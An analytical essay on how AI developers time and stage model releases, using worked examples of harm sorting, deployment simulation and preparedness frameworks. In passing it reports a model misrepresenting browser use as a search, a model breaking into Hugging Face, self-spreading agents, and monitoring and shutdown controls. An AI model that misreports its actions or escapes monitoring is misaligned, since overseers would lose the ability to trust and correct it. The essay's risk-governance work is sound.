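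The withdrawal was fast because Anthropic ran the models itself, but the decision was poorly targeted. If Anthropic is right about the evidence, millions of people lost access for more than two weeks over something they could do with other models. Better identity checks would at least have let American users continue.

Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks to make future decisions more consistent. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The last two help estimate the response window. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and promises to begin countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them.

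### Replaying old conversations through a new model

A developer can look for some faults before any user has the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (16 June 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details and replaces the old model's answer with one from the new model. Software then checks the new answers for known kinds of misbehaviour and searches for new kinds. The developer can examine every answer this way, so it does not depend on users to complain.

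OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing GPT‑5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur, then compared them with what happened in real use. It also made retrospective predictions for earlier models in the series. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as large. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether misbehaviour would rise or fall.

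Models also had trouble recognising the simulation as a test. GPT‑5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all the conventional tests. This makes the results more likely to match real behaviour.

The method would also have caught the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in these releases. GPT‑5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. That did little harm, but the same kind of check might reveal a more serious deception.

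Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its commands could change real files or websites. So OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. The company used 120,000 sessions in which employees had worked with GPT‑5.4 to preview how GPT‑5.5 would behave internally. When the imitating model had the original code and a record of earlier responses, a model that tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones did little better than chance.

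The method cannot measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so it would miss the one-in-a-million harm in the rollout example. Old conversations also cannot show what people will do with an ability that previous models lacked. The method, described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, keeps the start of each conversation fixed and replaces only the next answer. It could miss a harm that builds up over many answers, although OpenAI's early experiments found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns.

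OpenAI has used the results to find gaps in its other tests and to inform release decisions. Outside auditors can do something similar with public conversations, but less accurately. Predictions from one public collection were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent OpenAI data.

### Pressure to end a trial

A trial delays sales and frustrates people who want access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Some had good reason, because an organisation without access has to defend itself with weaker tools. The longer a trial lasts, the more power the developer has over who gets access to the better tools.

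Fable's release shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a trial ended at the right time. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for general release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable and called its safeguards robust enough. The company had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch, so it may have finished them that week, or it may have been cautious on 2 June. It admits that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, and that it accepted overly broad safeguards to do so.

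Some rollout stages have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable in subscriptions for two weeks, then remove it until the company had enough computing capacity. That schedule gave more people access at the start than afterwards, whereas a safety trial needs to start with fewer.

A developer can make it harder to cut a trial short by deciding beforehand what evidence it needs. By the rule of three, to be 95% confident that a harm occurs less than once in a million uses, the developer needs three million fully checked uses with no harmful event, or 300 million if it would notice only one event in 100.

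### The adaptation buffer

A developer that holds back its own model cannot stop others from building one like it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out that training the best model gets more expensive each year, but matching any given level of ability rapidly becomes cheaper. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip just a couple of years later. Keeping a dangerous ability away from everyone would therefore require more and more intrusive controls. She compares this with a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came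 under suspicion because soil contains traces of it.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute also stresses how much effort such controls take. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons required an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although there was at least a physical material to control.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread. Toner's examples of this work include helping infrastructure companies improve their security, building new defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She sees two ways to gain time for it. Developers can delay wide availability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or researchers can forecast a dangerous ability earlier.

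The buffer is a response window for society, and it may be too short. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, which would give defenders roughly eight to 14 months from the April announcement. On 8 October, six months after that announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

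Others also doubted that defenders could keep up. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. In October, experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered repairs the bottleneck.

Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail. Repairs could be too hard, or several new threats could arrive together. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already released much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She limits her argument to misuse by people, because society has much less experience with AI systems that might escape human control. She still thinks using the available time well is a better plan than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

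That plan depends on people outside the AI company finishing their work before the buffer ends. A developer that delays a release to help defenders should track how many machines are still unpatched, and decide in advance what it will do if too many remain when a rival catches up.

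## Sorting harms: a procedure with worked cases

Before a release, a developer can sort the harms it foresees, one at a time, into those it may correct later and those it must deal with first.

### Six questions

1. Could the first victim recover, with compensation if necessary? If not, the developer has to settle the harm before release, and the other questions only help it choose safeguards.
2. How does the harm grow, and how fast? The answer gives the response window, which the developer should write down as a range.
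3. Who would notice, and when? The answer should name a measure and the person who checks it. "Users would complain" is not enough without evidence of how many do.
4. Can the developer make the repair itself? If banks, customers or owners of software have to act, their delays count too.
5. Does the repair undo the harm or only stop it? If it can undo the harm, the window stays open until the chance to do so expires. If it only stops the harm, everything that happens before the repair counts towards the tolerable total.
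6. Does the slowest plausible response take less than half of the shortest plausible window? Half is the rule of thumb from industrial plant, and a developer can choose a stricter one.

This order saves work because a developer that starts with timing may spend weeks estimating how quickly it could respond to a harm that no response could put right.

The ranges matter because midpoints can mislead. Suppose a developer estimates a window of 20 to 60 days and a response time of 3 to 15 days. The midpoints are 40 and 9 days, so the response seems to need less than a quarter of the window. But a 15-day response would use three-quarters of a 20-day window, so the harm fails the test.

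### Three outcomes

| Outcome | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Leave to learning | The first victims can recover, a named person watches the harm, and even a slow response fits the window | Releases to everyone, monitors and corrects |
| Release in stages | The first victims can recover, but a full release would leave too little time, or the developer cannot yet estimate the window | Limits users, use or permissions, and widens access unless a stop condition applies |
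| Settle before release | The first victims cannot recover, or no useful stage would be small enough | Writes down how rare the harm must be, and waits until tests, blocks or limits on permissions make it that rare |

A stop condition consists of a threshold, a person who checks whether it has been crossed, and an action to take if it has. For example, if reviewers find more than 20 cases in a week, the engineer on duty restores the previous version that day. With only a promise to watch the situation closely, nobody has a reason to act on any particular day.

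Some harms fail the timing test even with staging. Suppose the developer waits for five reports, and people report one harmful event in 100, so the alarm comes after about 500 events. If another 100 events happen on each of the four days before the correction takes effect, the total is 900. For a developer that can tolerate 1,200 events, that is 75% of the window. With a tenth as many users, the alarm still comes after about 500 events but only 40 follow it, so the total is 45% of the window.

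If the developer could tolerate only 900 events, however, the 500 before the alarm would use 56% of the window, and making the stage smaller could not bring that below half. Staging an accumulating harm therefore works only if k/r (the reports needed for an alarm, divided by the reporting probability) is less than half the tolerable number of events. Otherwise the developer has to find another way to notice the harm, or settle it before release.

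### How OpenAI sorts dangers

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for a narrower purpose, to decide which dangers need safeguards in advance. Of the framework's five conditions, the closest to this procedure is that a danger be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework influenced the five conditions, and compares its own reports on capabilities and safeguards to Anthropic's policy.

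The condition does not depend on how long OpenAI would take to respond. The framework does mention timing in one of the arguments it lists that could justify a release, which is that monitors can catch malicious users before they do unacceptable harm, "within an acceptable time frame". OpenAI does not define how long is acceptable, so an outsider cannot check whether a release meets this standard.

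Where the framework does apply, it can require action before release. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for a tracked danger needs adequate safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" threshold it also needs them during development, which makes sense for harms that can begin in a test.

#### What left the framework

OpenAI built the first version, a beta from 2023, around four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The 2025 version made nuclear and radiological threats a "research category", which the company studies but does not yet track. It also split up model autonomy, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category and making long-range autonomy and self-replication research categories.

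OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removes persuasion from the framework altogether and assigns it to the company's published rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

Fortune (2025) reported mixed reactions. Several people praised the clearer categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall but complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose. Others objected to the removal of persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for removing it under the rules, which is that persuasion is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. He accepts that other teams and society should handle moderate persuasion risks, but fears that OpenAI will put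 off dealing with the greater ones until it is too late.

OpenAI instead refers to its definition of severe harm and argues that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. Whichever condition decided the matter, Mowshowitz has a good point that a developer has more time to respond to slow harms only if it starts measuring them early. Removing a harm from the list of harms to measure makes that less likely.

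#### Later changes

In May 2026 OpenAI brought manipulation back in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which also covers loss of control. Its severity threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand, so in effect it leaves most manipulation to learning.

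OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Less than three months later, the company was rewriting it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had decided the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

### Eight harms

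The windows and response times below are rough estimates. Some draw on past cases, and the rest are judgements that a developer should replace with its own figures.

| Harm | Could the first victim recover? | Estimated response window | Estimated response time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies | Usually | 2–6 months | 5–21 days | Leave to learning |
| Dependence and self-harm | Usually from dependence, often not from self-harm | 3–12 months for dependence, minutes to hours in a crisis | 1–2 months for dependence, days for a bad answer | Dependence: release in stages. Crisis answers: settle before release |
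| Sexual images made without consent | Not fully | Minutes to hours after someone shares one | 1–7 days | Settle before release |
| Fraud | From small losses | 1–8 weeks at full release | 1 day to 3 months | Release in stages |
| Influence operations | Usually | 6–24 months, or until the next vote | 1–6 months | Release in stages |
| Discovery of software flaws | Often, at a cost | 0–30 days after a patch comes out | 3–8 weeks | Finding flaws: release in stages. Writing exploits: settle before release |
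| Destructive acts by an agent | Only with a backup | Seconds, unless someone can undo the act | 1 hour to 3 days | Settle before release |
| Self-spreading agents | Uncertain | 5–60 hours | 1 hour to 3 weeks | Settle before release |

Of the cases here, only flattery can be left entirely to learning after release, partly because the cases are harms people worry about, and people worry most about harms that are hard to correct. Most everyday faults, such as a chatbot misquoting a returns policy, could also be left to learning.

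#### Flattery, dependence and self-harm

Most people can recover from a few weeks of excessive praise, and the developer can end it with a rollback, as OpenAI did in about five days in 2025. A milder fault might take three weeks to notice and correct, which is still well under two months. But users seldom complain about praise, so correcting it this quickly depends on the developer measuring flattery directly.

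Dependence on a chatbot grows over months, and the people affected may not think of it as a harm. The developer could keep a random group of users on the older version and compare the groups each month. Even then, a two-month response would use two-thirds of a three-month window. A smaller release limits how many users become dependent while the developer finds out, though it does not slow the process for any one user. A suitable stop condition might be that users of the new version see friends less often than the comparison group for two months in a row.

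The developer has to test answers to people in crisis before each release, because a person may act within the hour. But the standard for release should not be too strict. Suppose the old model gives a bad answer in 20% of difficult conversations and the new one in 8%. If the developer delays the new model until it reaches 5%, users are left with the worse one in the meantime. The developer should therefore switch these conversations to the new model as soon as tests show that it is clearly better, and keep improving it.

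#### Sexual images

Suppose a student uses an image tool to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude and posts the result in a group chat. Within minutes, dozens of people may have copies. The developer can ban the student that afternoon and improve its filter by the end of the week, but it cannot delete the copies or make anyone forget the image.

The developer can also discover the problem without real use, by having testers try to make such images from photographs of consenting adults. A popular product puts this ability in front of many people who would never have looked for a specialist tool, so the existence of other tools that produce these images is a weak defence.

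Strict filters will also refuse harmless requests, such as edits to holiday or medical pictures. Users will notice these refusals at once, complain, and lose little while they wait for a fix. The developer can therefore start with a filter that is too strict and correct the mistaken refusals after release.

#### Fraud and influence operations

In fraud, the harm to one victim may be complete in minutes, but the total grows as criminals find more victims. If the total would become intolerable within a week of a full release, a three-month response would come far too late. Releasing to only 2% of users would extend the window to 50 weeks, and a three-month response would take up about a quarter of it.

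This calculation assumes that the developer looks for fraud itself rather than waiting for reports from victims, which would arrive 50 times more slowly in the smaller release. It also assumes that criminals make up no larger a share of the early users than of the public. Their share may be much larger if the developer admits whoever applies first, so it should choose users at random or check their identities. Some features can do serious harm even in a small trial. A tool that copies anyone's voice from a short recording can cost the first victim her savings, so before the trial the developer should make the tool require the speaker's consent.

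OpenAI has a reasonable argument for leaving influence operations to monitoring. A test may show that a model writes persuasive posts, but not whether an operator will find anyone to read them. But a developer can also limit the release of a new ability that makes such operations cheaper, such as running hundreds of social media accounts. It can offer the ability to verified customers first, and stop the rollout if an operation using it gains a real audience.

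How fast a provider must respond also depends on the election date. Anthropic took at least five months from the first known activity to ban the company behind 70 fake news sites. By the half-window rule, a response that slow is acceptable only for operations that begin more than ten months before a vote. Providers can't suspend releases for ten months before every election, so they have to respond faster. They could suspend accounts on weaker evidence than usual if those accounts mass-produce material about a coming vote, and let the owners appeal.

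#### Software flaws

If timing were the only consideration, a developer would have to address this harm before release, because attackers can exploit a flaw within days of its patch, while owners take weeks to install the patch. But defenders need the same ability to find flaws, and withholding it from everyone would leave those flaws in place for attackers to exploit.

The developer can separate the two uses by offering searches for flaws to software makers first, then to verified defenders, and blocking requests for working exploits from everyone else. Its stop condition should depend on repairs as well as misuse. For instance, the developer might not widen access until maintainers have patched 80% of the serious flaws the model has found in common software. The condition also needs an exception in case a rival releases a similar model.

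#### Agents

The undo period for deletions should depend on how long someone would take to notice one. If an agent deletes an archive at 6 p.m. on Friday and the owner opens it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed, so Railway's 48-hour undo period would be too short. With a seven-day period, the owner would still have more than four days to restore the archive. The developer could then release the agent in stages, at least for deletions. Nobody can undo an email to a customer or a payment to a stranger, so the agent should still need a person's approval for those.

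For agents that spread, the estimate in the table assumes growth from one affected system to 1,000, which takes about ten doublings. That would take five hours if they spread as fast as OpenAI's agents joined their message board, and 60 hours if they spread as fast as the Shai-Hulud worm. OpenAI's new response target of about an hour is shorter than both, but its response in July took three weeks, and the company could not have repaired machines that belonged to others.

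Nobody has yet seen a model keep copying itself across the internet. OpenAI put self-replication among the research categories in 2025, citing the immaturity of its threat model. But when a harm might be irreversible, the lack of a good measure is a reason for more caution before release. The basic precautions also take fairly little effort. They are to keep the agent away from its own weights, payment methods and unmonitored computers.

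#### Biological misuse

Biological misuse should also be addressed before release, since nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads. A response window may still exist between a person's first questions to a model and a finished weapon. OpenAI's tests divide that work into five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and someone may need months to get through them. A provider that notices early might stop the person in time. Monitoring is therefore a valuable second defence, but it cannot be the main one, because the person may need the model for only one stage and do the rest unseen. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards before deployment once a model can help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. If a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

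### How a sorting goes wrong

An average response window can put a harm in the wrong group. Suppose half of a product's fraud cases are fake phone calls that succeed within an hour, and half are romance scams that take 60 days. The average window is about 30 days, so a ten-day response seems fast enough, but it would come too late for every victim of the phone calls. When the windows differ this much, the developer should sort the cases as two harms.

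A harm can also change groups as models improve. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe cyber risks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra met the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A sorting from early 2025 that left hacking to be corrected after release would by then have been badly out of date.

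The most common mistake is to assume monitoring that nobody provides. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts a day and ten reviewers can each check 80, leaving 200 unchecked each day. After 30 days, 6,000 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits more than a week to be checked. After 90 days, it waits more than three weeks. Night cover is also expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled at all times takes at least five people on 40-hour contracts.

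A developer that wrongly rates a system as harmless may not monitor it, and then it lacks the evidence that would correct the rating. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That rule depends on a model's general ability, so staff no longer have to predict which test will go wrong.

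Faster shutdown does not make up for missing detection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that it automatically halts training if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic halt could have changed the course of the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the 35-second stop alone could not have prevented it, because nobody at OpenAI gave the order until the break-in was over.

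### How often to repeat the sorting

A developer should repeat the sorting about every three months, and before any release that gives a model new permissions or new kinds of users. The three-month interval is based on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

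Nobody has measured how response windows shrink as time horizons grow. If we cautiously assume that a window halves whenever the horizon doubles, a response that just meets the half-window rule now would fill the whole window after 3.6 months.

| Time since the last sorting | Growth in time horizon | Share of the window that the same response now takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 89% |
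| 6 months | 3.2 times | 159% |
| 12 months | 10 times | 504% |

Many harms will not speed up this much. A refund chatbot does not become more dangerous because other models can write longer programs. The assumption suits hacking and agents best. The developer can review other harms less often if their response windows have hardly changed over several reviews.

An annual review made more sense at the older pace. METR (2026) had put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025, which implies a little over threefold growth a year instead of tenfold.

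The doubling time is more certain than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would move a doubling time of 3.6 months by at most about eleven days. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested bias that could affect the doubling time as well.

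Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. The best models had passed the flat range by March 2025, so it does not explain the fast growth since.

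This makes time horizons better for scheduling reviews than for predicting when a particular harm will become possible. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 100 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to 100 in about seven months. But if the starting point were off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, it could take anywhere from two and a half to eleven months.

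An attacker's standard of success also differs from METR's. METR's time horizon is based on tasks that a model completes half the time, but an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once even if each attempt works only 1% of the time. Attacks may therefore become practical well before the time horizon reaches their length. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messier ones. A developer can reduce both uncertainties by testing the specific attack many times on a realistic copy of the target.

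A developer should repeat the relevant part of the sorting for any update that changes how a model treats people, without waiting for the next quarterly review, even if the model has become no more capable. OpenAI's 2025 framework normally requires no additional safety measures for a fine-tuned model if the original was below the High threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. That may be adequate for weapons, but the flattering GPT-4o update, which began to reach users nine days after OpenAI published the framework, was dangerous because the model's behaviour had changed.
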